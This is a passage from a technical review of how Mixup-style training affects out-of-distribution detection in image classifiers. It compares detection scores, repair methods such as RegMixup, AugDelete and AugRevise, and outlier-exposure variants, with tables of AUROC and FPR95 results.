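In the second row, energy ranks the OOD image above the ID image, although the maximum logit and MSP both rank them correctly. A small rise in the background logits is enough to reverse the energy ranking.

Whether a score is softmax-based or logit-based is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to how well it holds up after this kind of training. MSP and GEN lose much less detection performance than energy does here, but ODIN, which also ends in a softmax, did badly after Mixup in the CIFAR-10 tests.

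A score whose performance drops little from the first recipe to the second may still not be the best one. In the ResNet-50 table, the best score on the first recipe is NNGuide at 86.7%, and the best on the second is GEN at 82.5%. Changing the score recovers much of the loss but not all of it.

### Other convolutional networks and transformers

Xiong and colleagues found that GEN also declined much less than energy on two other convolutional architectures. GEN lost 0.9 points on RegNet and 1.6 on MobileNet, while energy lost 14.2 and 10.0. NNGuide lost even more than energy on both. On RegNet it fell from 87.1% to 42.8%, which is worse than guessing.

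The drop varies widely between architectures. With the maximum logit, WideResNet-50 fell from 78.7% to 66.6% on near-OOD images and from 89.0% to 68.3% on far-OOD images. MobileNetV2 lost 7.9 points on far-OOD images but gained 1.9 on near-OOD ones. Its accuracy also improved the least of the networks, by 0.3 points.

For transformers, Xiong and colleagues tested only second-recipe checkpoints. The values are again averages over near-OOD and far-OOD.

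| Network | KNN | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 80.5 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 77.3 | 69.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.5 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 70.7 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50, for comparison | 79.9 | 77.0 | 72.8 | 52.9 | 53.5 |

KNN and MSP beat energy and ASH on both transformers, as they do on ResNet-50, but by less. These figures don't show how much the transformers' training recipe worsened detection, because there are no transformers trained with the first recipe to compare them with. ASH might do badly on transformers under any recipe, since its designers developed it on convolutional networks.

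Krumpl and colleagues ran a smaller test on four ViT-B/16 networks trained with different methods, in which KNN and GRAM again held up better than scores that reshape activations. They take this result as support for an existing suspicion that many detectors are implicitly tuned to the activations of convolutional networks. Mixing is a competing explanation, and neither set of transformer results can separate the two.

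### Matching the detector to the network

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to measure how much the choice of detector depends on the network. The group of OOD images accounts for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the network on its own for 10%, and the detector on its own for 7%. The pairing of network and detector accounts for another 21%.

The 21% is the variation that remains after accounting for some networks being better with every detector and some detectors being better on every network. In the torchvision results, for example, moving from the first recipe to the second worsens energy by 30 points and KNN by less than one, so energy beats KNN on the first network but trails it by 27 points on the second. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD images, on which most detectors do poorly, the share rose to about a third. These shares cover all 56 networks, including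 many that differ from the baseline for reasons unrelated to mixing, so they don't measure the effect of Mixup.

A detector's average over many networks can also hide poor performance on some of them. SCALE, a relative of ASH, has the best average rank of the 21 detectors, although its AUROC drops clearly on the more accurate networks. Most of the 56 networks use neither Mixup nor CutMix, so SCALE's average rank mostly reflects its results on those networks. For networks trained with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend KNN, GRAM or a variant of the Mahalanobis score, or else testing several detectors on the specific network.

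### How much of the loss comes from mixing

The second torchvision recipe is a poor test of Mixup because it changes many training settings at once. PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* lists 600 epochs of training, label smoothing at 0.1, Mixup at α = 0.2 and no weight decay on the normalisation layers, among other settings. Xiong and colleagues give about 100 epochs for the first recipe. The second recipe also includes CutMix, Random Erasing, TrivialAugment and a running average of the weights. In Xiong and colleagues' controlled tests on ImageNet-200, label smoothing alone harmed detection with the maximum logit more than Mixup and CutMix together did, although on CIFAR-100 it did less harm than they did. Part of the damage to the released checkpoint may therefore come from settings other than Mixup and CutMix.

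Training time also seems to matter. On ImageNet-200, Xiong and colleagues trained one network with the second recipe for 100 epochs and another for 200. The longer run lowered the maximum logit's average AUROC from 82.8% to 82.0% and raised FPR95 on far-OOD images from 52% to 61%. Doubling the length of plain training made almost no difference. Soft labels may therefore do more harm the longer a network trains on them, and the released ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs.

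Two other checkpoints in the survey suggest that this is not a general rule. They come from timm, another library of image models, and follow recipes called A2 and A3. OpenMixup's *Mixup ImageNet Benchmarks* lists the same mixing strengths for both, α = 0.1 for Mixup and α = 1 for CutMix, with 300 epochs for A2 and 100 for A3. In the survey, A2 has an average AUROC of 86.7% and A3 only 79.1%, so here the longer run did better. This gap is larger than the one between Mixup and the baseline, even though A2 and A3 use the same α values. Both recipes also replace the usual cross-entropy with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, which may change the effect of mixing.

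The plain Mixup checkpoint is the most puzzling case. In the controlled test at α = 0.2, Mixup raised the maximum logit's FPR95 on far-OOD images only from 34% to 36%, but the released network's FPR95 on iNaturalist is 58%, compared with 31% for the baseline.

Krumpl and colleagues don't state where the checkpoint came from or which α its makers used. A likely source is the CutMix code repository, *Official Pytorch implementation of CutMix regularizer* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019), which includes a Mixup ResNet-50 with 77.42% accuracy and a CutMix one with 78.60%. The survey's figures are close, at 77.55% and 78.62%. The repository gives training settings for CutMix (300 epochs, α = 1, mixing in every batch) but no α for Mixup.

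The released Mixup network was probably trained with stronger mixing than the controlled run at α = 0.2. Its accuracy is 77.6% and its calibration error is 20.4%. If it were overconfident by that much, its average confidence would be about 98%, which is implausible after training on blended labels. It is more likely underconfident, with an average confidence near 57%. Weak Mixup doesn't usually make a network this underconfident. The ImageNet network that Pinto and colleagues trained at α = 0.1 was still slightly overconfident, and Thulasidasan and colleagues found the best calibration at α between 0.2 and 0.4. Yun and colleagues used α = 0.5 and α = 1 for Mixup on CIFAR-100, so a similar value on ImageNet would not be surprising.

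Mixing strength is unlikely to fully explain why the released models do worse, because the CutMix checkpoint also does worse than its controlled counterpart, and both used α = 1 if the checkpoint comes from the repository. With the maximum logit, FPR95 was 54% on far-OOD images in the ImageNet-200 test and is 71% on iNaturalist for the released network. Other differences include the released network's longer training, larger size and five times as many classes, any of which could increase the harm.

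The repository also offers its own plain ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 76.32%. If that network had the same training schedule as the other two, comparing all three on out-of-distribution detection would rule out the schedule as a cause of any difference and give a much cleaner estimate of how much mixing hurt detection.

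## RegMixup and other ways to repair Mixup for detection

RegMixup, AugRevise and AugDelete are meant to keep Mixup's accuracy gains without worsening OOD detection. RegMixup and AugRevise change the training loss, while AugDelete retrains the last layer of an already trained network. All three use only the original training images.

### Adding clean images to the loss

Pinto and colleagues blamed Mixup's poor detection on the lack of clean, unmixed images in training. RegMixup therefore trains on both kinds:

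loss = CE(clean image, one-hot label) + η · CE(blend, blended label)

where CE is cross-entropy and η sets the weight of the blends. Accuracy did not depend much on η, so they used η = 1.

At each training step, the code draws one λ from Beta(α, α) and blends every image in the batch with another image from the same batch. The network processes both the clean and blended batches, and a single update reduces the sum of their losses. Training took about 1.5 times as long as plain training, compared with 1.2 times for Mixup. The trained network takes no more compute to run than a plain one.

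With ordinary Mixup at α = 10, nearly every training image is a fairly even blend of two images, unlike anything in the test set, and accuracy suffers. RegMixup can mix this strongly without that problem because half of its training images are unmixed. The table gives validation accuracy for a WideResNet28-10 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 81.04 | 80.66 | 79.24 | 78.40 |
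| RegMixup, η = 1 | 80.86 | 81.72 | 82.51 | 82.27 |

Pinto and colleagues chose α = 20 for CIFAR-10 and α = 10 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet based on accuracy alone, so the detection results do not benefit from tuning on OOD images.

Strong mixing also lets the blends serve as pseudo-outliers, which are stand-ins for OOD images made from training images alone. At α = 10 the larger label has an average weight of 0.59, so a blend of a dog and a cat is labeled roughly half dog and half cat. The network learns to make low-entropy predictions on clean images and high-entropy ones on images between two classes, a pattern Pinto and colleagues call an entropy barrier.

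RegMixup also avoids the general underconfidence that Mixup caused on CIFAR-10. Calibration error was lowest at temperatures between 1.12 and 1.31 for all five RegMixup networks, so they were still slightly overconfident.

But RegMixup's loss controls only the differences between logits, not their overall level. Suppose a ten-class network gives a clean image a logit of 16 for its class and 0 for the other nine, and gives an even blend of two classes logits of 16 for both and 0 for the other eight. Both outputs fit their labels almost perfectly. MSP is 1.00 for the clean image and 0.50 for the blend, as intended. But the maximum logit is 16 for both, and the energy score is higher for the blend (16.7) than for the clean image (16.0). Low confidence on blends therefore doesn't guarantee low logit-based scores. Xiong and colleagues found that RegMixup did not reliably separate the maximum logits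 of clean and blended images.

### The original results

Pinto and colleagues found that RegMixup beat plain training in all 12 of their CIFAR comparisons. For the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, AUROC was 96.7% with RegMixup, 96.0% with plain training and 87.5% with Mixup. The table gives RegMixup's AUROC, with the gain over plain training in brackets.

| Training set and network | Other CIFAR set as OOD | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
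|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28-10 | 89.63 (+1.0) | 96.72 (+0.7) | 90.19 (+3.8) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 89.63 (+1.0) | 95.39 (+2.2) | 90.04 (+2.2) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-10 | 81.27 (+0.2) | 89.32 (+9.6) | 83.13 (+2.1) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 79.44 (+0.1) | 88.66 (+6.2) | 82.56 (+2.7) |

The average gain is 2.7 points, but more than half of the total gain comes from SVHN. When one CIFAR dataset is used as the OOD set for the other, the gain is a point or less.

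The comparison with plain training is fairer than the one with Mixup, because Pinto and colleagues apparently used the same energy-equivalent score for RegMixup and the plain network. However, RegMixup processes twice as many images per step, and they did not give plain training the same extra computation. This difference probably matters little, since doubling the length of plain training barely changed detection in the ImageNet-200 tests by Xiong and colleagues. An ensemble of five plain networks, which takes five times as much computation to train and run, beat RegMixup in eight of the 12 comparisons.

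On ImageNet, RegMixup reached 57.1%, compared with 56.0% for plain training. The only OOD test set was ImageNet-O, which Zhang and colleagues, who built the OpenOOD benchmark, consider biased. The one-point gain is therefore weak evidence that RegMixup improves detection of other OOD images.

Adding clean images to CutMix training usually did not improve detection. Pinto and colleagues tried the same loss with CutMix images in place of Mixup blends, and AUROC improved in only four of 12 comparisons and fell by half a point on average. A lack of clean images therefore can't be the only reason mixing harms detection. One possible explanation is that CutMix images make poor pseudo-outliers, since each region is a piece of an ordinary photograph.

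### Later tests of RegMixup

Other teams have found smaller and less consistent gains. The table below gives AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images. The maximum logit results come from Xiong and colleagues, and the ImageNet results for other scores come from Zhang and colleagues. The MSP results for RegMixup on CIFAR probably come from OpenOOD, because they appear in a comparison by Xiong and colleagues that otherwise repeats OpenOOD's published figures.

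| Training set | Score | Plain | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 89.19 / 93.18 |
| | MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 87.47 / 90.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum logit | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.22 / 82.40 |
| | MSP | 80.27 / 77.76 | 80.83 / 79.04 |
| ImageNet-200 | Maximum logit | 82.90 / 91.11 | 82.85 / 91.10 |
| | MSP | 83.34 / 90.13 | 84.13 / 90.81 |
| | ASH | 82.38 / 93.90 | 79.38 / 92.74 |
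| ImageNet-1K | MSP | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.04 / 86.31 |
| | ReAct | 77.38 / 93.67 | 77.68 / 92.45 |
| | ASH | 78.17 / 95.74 | 78.45 / 95.35 |

With the maximum logit, RegMixup helps on both CIFAR datasets and makes almost no difference on ImageNet-200, where the averages are 86.97% and 87.00%. With MSP, it gains about a point on ImageNet-1K and slightly less on ImageNet-200, but loses half a point on CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 results come from different training runs, with accuracies of 96.3% and 95.8%, so the choice of score may not be the only reason they differ.

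RegMixup does worst with ASH and ReAct, which depend heavily on the activation patterns of plain networks. ASH drops three points on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, and both scores get worse on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-1K, AugMix, which keeps one-hot labels, beats RegMixup with all three scores, including by 3.7 points with ASH on near-OOD images.

These comparisons don't report KNN separately, but a measurement by Pinto and colleagues gives one reason to expect it to work well with RegMixup. They compared how tightly each class's features cluster with the distance between clusters, and RegMixup had the best-separated clusters on most versions of corrupted CIFAR-10. KNN relies on that kind of structure, although the measurement included no OOD images.

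OpenOOD also includes a harder "full-spectrum" test, which counts corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes as ID. If dogs are a known class, for example, a good detector should accept a blurred photo of a dog. On ImageNet-1K, RegMixup raised MSP's score by only half a point in this test. With SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, RegMixup raised near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 64.7% but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 83.0% to 81.2%.

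*One Model, Many Behaviors* surveys 56 networks and reports an average AUROC of 88.1% for RegMixup, compared with 89.1% for the baseline and 84.1% for Mixup. RegMixup's FPR95 was 45.9%, against 42.1% for the baseline. Averaged over 21 scores, RegMixup avoids most of Mixup's loss but doesn't improve on plain training.

The survey and OpenOOD probably tested the same ImageNet-1K network, since they report accuracies of 76.69% and 76.68%. Pinto and colleagues report 77.68% for theirs. When no official checkpoint was available, OpenOOD fine-tuned a plain network for 30 epochs at a low learning rate, and the lower accuracy suggests that it did so here. If so, both results are for a plain network fine-tuned with RegMixup, which would resemble the baseline more than a network trained with RegMixup from the start would.

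### Why RegMixup needs strong mixing

Mixing strength has opposite effects on Mixup and RegMixup. Xiong and colleagues varied α for RegMixup on ImageNet-200, again using the maximum logit as the detection score. The values are averages over near-OOD and far-OOD.

| Training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 86.5 | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| RegMixup | 81.5 | 82.1 | 87.0 |

The improvement at α = 10 fits the idea of pseudo-outliers. A blend that is 95% dog is still a recognisable dog, so training the network to be less confident about it can only make dogs harder to distinguish from everything else. An even blend is a better stand-in for an unfamiliar image.

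The low values at α = 0.2 are harder to understand. RegMixup scores five points below both plain training (87.0%) and ordinary Mixup (86.5%), even though its loss is half one and half the other. Xiong and colleagues don't explain this. Their recommendation to mix strongly is probably sound, but the size of the drop from weak mixing needs an independent check.

Another option is to vary the mixing distribution instead of fixing α. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this by applying Dynamic-β Mixup to DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels. The method lowered the FPR95 of KNN by 5.4 points on ImageNet-1K. The experiment used only a feature-based score, the kind that Mixup harms least, so it doesn't show whether varying the distribution protects the logits.

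### Retraining only the last layer

RegMixup requires training with a new loss, so it can't be applied to a network that is already trained. AugDelete, by Xiong and colleagues, keeps the trained network's features and replaces only its final linear layer. It runs every training image through the network once, stores the features, and trains a new linear layer on them with cross-entropy, one-hot labels, and no Mixup or other augmentation. Xiong and colleagues trained the layer for 15 epochs and found that 20% to 30% of the training images were enough to get the full benefit.

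The table gives results for the ResNet-50 trained with the second torchvision recipe, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD, with the first recipe for comparison.

| Score | First recipe | Second recipe | Second recipe with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 80.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| GEN | 83.3 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| MSP | 80.6 | 77.0 | 81.6 |
| Maximum logit | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 82.4 | 57.0 | 83.1 |
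| Energy | 82.7 | 52.9 | 81.8 |
| ASH | 84.0 | 53.5 | 81.7 |
| NNGuide | 86.7 | 65.8 | 77.5 |

The maximum logit recovers all ten points it had lost, and energy recovers 29 of its 30. Accuracy falls only from 80.9% to 80.3%. KNN's result can't change, because KNN doesn't use the final layer. Since the features are identical before and after, they must still have contained the information needed to detect OOD images, and the old final layer used it badly.

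The features are still somewhat damaged, however. NNGuide, which uses both features and logits, stays nine points below its result on the first recipe. The maximum logit's FPR95 improves from 84.8% to 63.1% but was 53.0% with the first recipe, so a problem remains among the lowest-scoring ID images despite the full recovery in AUROC. The recovery is also uneven, with the repaired network scoring two points above the first recipe on near-OOD images and two points below it on far-OOD ones.

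This checkpoint's training included label smoothing and other changes, so its recovery doesn't isolate the damage caused by mixing. Xiong and colleagues came closer to isolating it with controlled runs that applied AugDelete to ResNet-18 networks trained with and without Mixup and CutMix. The table gives the average AUROC for the maximum logit.

| Training set | Plain | Plain with AugDelete | Mixing | Mixing with AugDelete |
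|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 85.8 |

Retraining the last layer of a plain network changes little, so the large gains after mixing come from removing the effect of soft labels and not from the retraining itself. On CIFAR-10 the repaired network is better than the plain one. That agrees with the KNN results, which suggested that mixing improves the features there. (This holds whichever of the two swapped CIFAR-10 rows belongs to mixing.)

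On ImageNet-200, AugDelete recovers only 0.7 of the 1.9 points lost. The remaining 1.2 points are close to the one point KNN lost on the same networks, which suggests that mixing also slightly damaged the features. Most of the harm therefore seems to be in the final layer for the CIFAR datasets and the released ResNet-50, but not for ImageNet-200.

AugDelete also partly explains why activation-shaping scores do badly on transformers. Retraining the last layer raised ASH from 65.5% to 86.4% on the second-recipe ViT-B/16, four points above KNN, and from 69.9% to 83.9% on Swin-T. Since the architecture and features stayed the same, much of ASH's poor performance on these two networks must have come from their final layers.

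Results on other convolutional networks vary. With the maximum logit, WideResNet-50 rose from 67.4% to 80.3% but remained below the 83.9% it reached with its first recipe. MobileNetV2 gained two points of AUROC but lost two points of accuracy.

Xiong and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the whole network without the augmentations instead of only the last layer. This raised average AUROC slightly on ResNet-50 but lowered it by 3.5 points on Swin-T, and it reduced accuracy on both by more than AugDelete did. Retraining only the last layer is therefore safer, and it also takes less compute.

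### A loss that separates blends from clean images

AugRevise, from the same paper by Xiong and colleagues, is for networks trained from scratch. It starts from RegMixup's loss, drops label smoothing, keeps Random Erasing and TrivialAugment, and finishes with AugDelete. Its main addition is a "virtual separation loss", meant to give clean images higher logits than mixed images.

Let S be the sum of the exponentials of an image's logits, so that the energy score is log S, and let m be the larger of λ and 1−λ. The loss compares a clean image with a blend through the ratio

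P = S(blend) / [S(clean) + S(blend)]

and trains P towards the target m/(m+1), using a two-outcome cross-entropy:

separation loss = −(1 − target) · log(1 − P) − target · log P

Xiong and colleagues state that this loss makes the clean image's maximum logit 1/m times the blend's. For an even blend, that would be twice as large. The formula does not do this. The loss is lowest when P equals the target, which happens when

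S(blend) = m · S(clean)

Taking logarithms gives

energy(clean) − energy(blend) = log(1/m)

The factor m applies to the sums of exponentials, so it sets a difference between energy scores rather than a ratio between logits. The difference is 0.11 when one image has 90% of the weight and 0.36 when it has 70%. It is largest for an even blend, at log 2, or 0.69.

The maximum logits end up slightly further apart. Because the maximum logit equals the energy score plus log MSP, a network that also fits the blended label exactly has a maximum logit of about

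energy(clean) + 2 log m

on the blend. If the clean image's top logit is 16, an even blend's is therefore 14.6, whereas the stated ratio would make it 8.

The loss also sets a target, not a minimum, so it can't produce an arbitrarily wide energy gap between clean images and blends. If a blend's energy is already three points below the clean image's, P is smaller than the target and the loss pushes the two energies closer together.

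Even a small gap may be useful, because cross-entropy doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. In the earlier example, an even blend could fit its label perfectly and still have an energy score 0.7 above the clean image's. The separation loss would put it 0.7 below. In trained networks, Xiong and colleagues found that the new loss made blends easier to tell from ID images and harder to tell from OOD images than RegMixup did, as intended.

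### How well AugRevise works

Xiong and colleagues tested the change to mixing on its own by leaving out the other augmentations and comparing RegMixup with the AugRevise version of Mixup. The table shows the average AUROC for the maximum logit.

| Training set | Plain | RegMixup | Mixup with AugRevise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 87.7 |

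The AugRevise version is better on all three datasets. On ImageNet-200, the difference is clearer in FPR95 than in AUROC. AugRevise has an FPR95 of 42.1%, compared with 48.0% for RegMixup and 46.9% for plain training.

The separation loss may not account for all of this gain. AugRevise ends with AugDelete, and Xiong and colleagues don't state whether these runs included that step. In the α sweep, AugRevise reached 87.3% on ImageNet-200 at α = 0.2, while RegMixup reached 81.5%. But at that strength about two in three blends are more than 90% one image, and for those the loss targets an energy gap below 0.11. A target that small seems unlikely to add nearly six points by itself.

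The full AugRevise recipe improves every score on every dataset in the next table, which again gives average AUROC, before and after.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.4 → 93.5 | 79.0 → 82.5 | 86.7 → 87.9 | 80.6 → 84.8 |
| Maximum logit | 89.3 → 94.0 | 80.4 → 83.7 | 87.0 → 87.9 | 83.0 → 84.8 |
| Energy | 89.4 → 94.2 | 80.3 → 84.1 | 86.7 → 87.8 | 82.7 → 84.8 |
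| KNN | 91.8 → 95.0 | 81.3 → 83.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 | 80.6 → 82.6 |
| NNGuide | 85.2 → 94.2 | 80.8 → 84.5 | 87.8 → 89.3 | 86.7 → 87.2 |

Ordinary mixing harmed NNGuide more than any other score on ImageNet-200, but with AugRevise it is the best of the five on that dataset. The averages don't show two drops. NNGuide falls by 1.1 points on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, and KNN falls by 0.3 points on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200.

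On CIFAR-10, most of the gain probably comes from TrivialAugment rather than from mixing. TrivialAugment alone raised the maximum logit's average from 89.3% to 93.7%, and the full recipe reached 94.0%. On ImageNet-200, TrivialAugment alone made no difference, so the 0.9-point gain there is better evidence that the revised loss helps.

On ImageNet-200, LogitNorm matches AugRevise at detection, with both averaging 87.9% with MSP. LogitNorm doesn't use mixing and instead trains with logit vectors scaled to a fixed length. AugRevise has higher classification accuracy, at 87.7% compared with 86.0% for LogitNorm.

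On ImageNet-1K, the choice of repair involves a trade-off between accuracy and detection. Xiong and colleagues trained AugRevise from scratch for 100 epochs and got 77.7% accuracy and an average AUROC of 84.8%. The second torchvision recipe gets 80.9% accuracy after 600 epochs. Fine-tuning the second-recipe network with AugRevise for ten epochs gave 79.9% accuracy and almost the same AUROC as training from scratch (84.6%), but FPR95 on far-OOD images was six points worse. For a downloaded checkpoint, AugDelete keeps slightly more accuracy (80.3%) but has a lower average AUROC (83.1%).

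In the studies discussed here, only the team that devised AugDelete and AugRevise tests them, whereas other teams have tested RegMixup and found smaller gains than first reported. AugDelete would be easier to check than AugRevise, because the checkpoints are public and the repair takes only one pass through the training images and a short training run on a single layer.

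## Training on mixtures that contain outliers

RegMixup and AugRevise use only the original training images, so even their most ambiguous blends contain only the training classes. Other methods build on outlier exposure, which adds auxiliary outliers (images from outside the training classes) without blending them. Some of these methods blend the outliers with training images, and others blend them with one another.

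### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be unsure about outliers. Their loss is

loss = CE(ID image, one-hot label) + η · CE(outlier, uniform label)

where the uniform label gives every class the same weight, and η, now the weight of the outliers, is 0.5 for images. With ten classes, the second term is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 0.1.

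They trained each network normally and then fine-tuned it for ten epochs with this loss. The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, from which they removed every CIFAR image. The average AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The method also helped with inputs quite unlike the outliers. A house-number classifier fine-tuned with natural photographs as outliers got better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs.

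This loss directly trains MSP but not the logit-based scores, because, like RegMixup's loss, it does not constrain the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a version for the energy score. It penalises ID images that score below one margin and outliers that score above another.

### Blending a training image with an outlier

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name, MixOE, for detecting OOD inputs that differ from the training classes only in detail, such as a new species of bird shown to a bird classifier. Outlier exposure did not help with these inputs. In a two-dimensional projection of the network's features, ordinary web images lay around the outside of the training classes, while many of the unfamiliar birds lay close to or inside them.

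MixOE fills the space between by blending an ID image with an outlier:

x̃ = λ · x(ID) + (1−λ) · x(outlier)

ỹ = λ · y(ID) + (1−λ) · u

where u is the uniform label and λ comes from Beta(α, α), as in Mixup. The full loss is

loss = CE(ID image, one-hot label) + η · CE(blend, blended label)

MixOE's loss is RegMixup's loss with an outlier in place of the second training image. The linear version of MixOE blends pixels, and the "cut" version pastes a patch, as CutMix does. If λ were always 0, MixOE would be the same as outlier exposure.

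Suppose there are ten classes and λ is 0.2. Ordinary mixing of a dog and a cat gives the label 0.2 dog and 0.8 cat, so the largest target is 0.8. If MixOE blends the same dog with an outlier, the target is 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 for the dog class and 0.08 for each of the other nine. The table shows the largest target for other values of λ.

| λ | Ordinary mixing of two classes | MixOE |
|---|---|---|
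| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Ordinary Mixup splits each label between at most two classes, so the target confidence never falls below 0.5, however unfamiliar the blended image looks. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why it does little to help detect OOD images far from the training data. In MixOE, the target confidence keeps falling as the outlier's share of the image grows, down to one divided by the number of classes.

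The floor applies only to the targets, so a network trained on two-class blends can still give an OOD image a top probability of 0.3 if it cannot determine which classes the image resembles. MultiMix also produces targets below the floor, without using outliers, by blending many training examples at once. But MixOE more directly teaches the network that some inputs resemble no class.

### MixOE on unfamiliar birds, cars and aircraft

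Zhang and colleagues built four tests from datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. In each, they trained a classifier on 90 to 200 classes and used images from 10 to 55 held-out classes as fine-grained OOD images. Images from the other three datasets served as coarse-grained OOD images, so the bird classifier, for example, also had to reject cars. They repeated each test with three random choices of held-out classes.

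The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. After training it on the known classes, they fine-tuned it for ten epochs with each method. The outliers came from WebVision, a set of images from Google and Flickr, from which they removed 491,000 images related to the four test subjects. The next table uses MSP scores and lists FPR95, averaged over the three splits, for coarse-grained and then fine-grained OOD images. The FPR95 values were converted from the share of OOD images rejected.

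| Training | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.8 / 78.6 | 12.6 / 43.9 | 11.5 / 67.2 | 31.3 / 77.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.2 / 79.9 | 0.1 / 47.5 | 6.6 / 69.0 | 2.0 / 78.6 |
| Ordinary mixing, linear | 20.7 / 75.0 | 14.6 / 40.9 | 12.0 / 65.3 | 29.0 / 75.1 |
| Ordinary mixing, cut | 32.9 / 75.1 | 24.7 / 34.8 | 14.4 / 64.8 | 35.7 / 75.3 |
| MixOE, linear | 8.8 / 72.5 | 0.4 / 37.0 | 5.1 / 61.5 | 13.7 / 73.3 |
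| MixOE, cut | 0.7 / 70.5 | 0.1 / 31.1 | 6.1 / 59.8 | 8.1 / 73.3 |

Outlier exposure nearly solves the coarse-grained tests but slightly worsens results on the fine-grained ones. Both versions of MixOE improve on plain training in every column. On the fine-grained tests, they lower FPR95 by 4 to 13 points and raise AUROC by 1 to 3 points. Fine-grained detection remains largely unsolved, since even the better version accepts about 73% of the unfamiliar birds as familiar.

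Ordinary mixing, without outliers, also improves MSP on the fine-grained tests in all four datasets, which it rarely does elsewhere. However, the cut version worsens coarse-grained detection on every dataset and doubles FPR95 on the car dataset. A car classifier trained this way is better at detecting unfamiliar cars but worse at detecting unrelated objects, such as birds.

For the "ordinary mixing" here, Zhang and colleagues kept the clean images in the loss, as RegMixup does, so it differs slightly from Mixup and CutMix. They chose α from 0.4, 1 and 2, but RegMixup works best with much stronger mixing, so a larger α might have narrowed MixOE's lead.

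In the coarse-grained test on birds, outlier exposure beats MixOE by a wide margin. One likely reason is that MixOE rarely trains the network on a nearly pure outlier. The linear version used α = 1, so only one blend in ten contains less than 10% of the ID image.

Adding outlier exposure to ordinary mixing does not work either. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell by up to 10 points, and the share of OOD images rejected fell as much as 10 points below plain training for coarse-grained images and 20 for fine-grained ones. They attribute this to manifold intrusion, in which outliers and two-class blends overlap in the network's features even though outliers have uniform labels and blends have labels split between two classes. MixOE avoids the conflict because all its blends follow a single rule.

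### MixOE on standard benchmarks

MixOE improves OOD detection much less for everyday object classes. In the OpenOOD benchmark, which has the same lead author as MixOE, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with images from 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. On CIFAR-10, MixOE had an AUROC of 88.7% for near-OOD images and 91.9% for far-OOD images, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for MSP after plain training. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.7 to 0.8 points, so the near-OOD gain may be noise. Outlier exposure reached 94.8% and 96.0%. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD images, AUROC was 80.3% for plain training, 81.0% for MixOE and 88.3% for outlier exposure.

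The choice of detection score accounts for part of MixOE's weakness. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced LogitGap, a score that subtracts the average of the runner-up logits from the largest one:

LogitGap = v₍₁₎ − average of v₍₂₎, …, v₍N₎

where v₍₁₎ is the largest logit, v₍₂₎ the second largest, and so on. By default N is a fifth of the number of classes. With ten classes, that leaves only the gap between the two largest logits.

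The next table shows averages over OpenOOD's six OOD sets for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The paper describes FPR95 twice, once with ID as the positive class and once with OOD, so its FPR95 values are best compared only with one another.

| Training | FPR95, original score | FPR95, LogitGap | AUROC, original score | AUROC, LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (MSP) | 37.2 | 34.9 | 89.8 | 90.6 |
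| MixOE | 39.5 | 31.2 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 14.9 | 14.5 | 95.9 | 96.1 |

With its original score, presumably MSP, MixOE has a worse FPR95 than plain training. Switching to LogitGap lowers MixOE's FPR95 by 8.3 points, to below that of plain training with either score. AUROC rises by only half a point, so LogitGap mainly changes how the detector treats inputs near the threshold. Outlier exposure gains almost nothing from LogitGap, but its FPR95 is still less than half of MixOE's.

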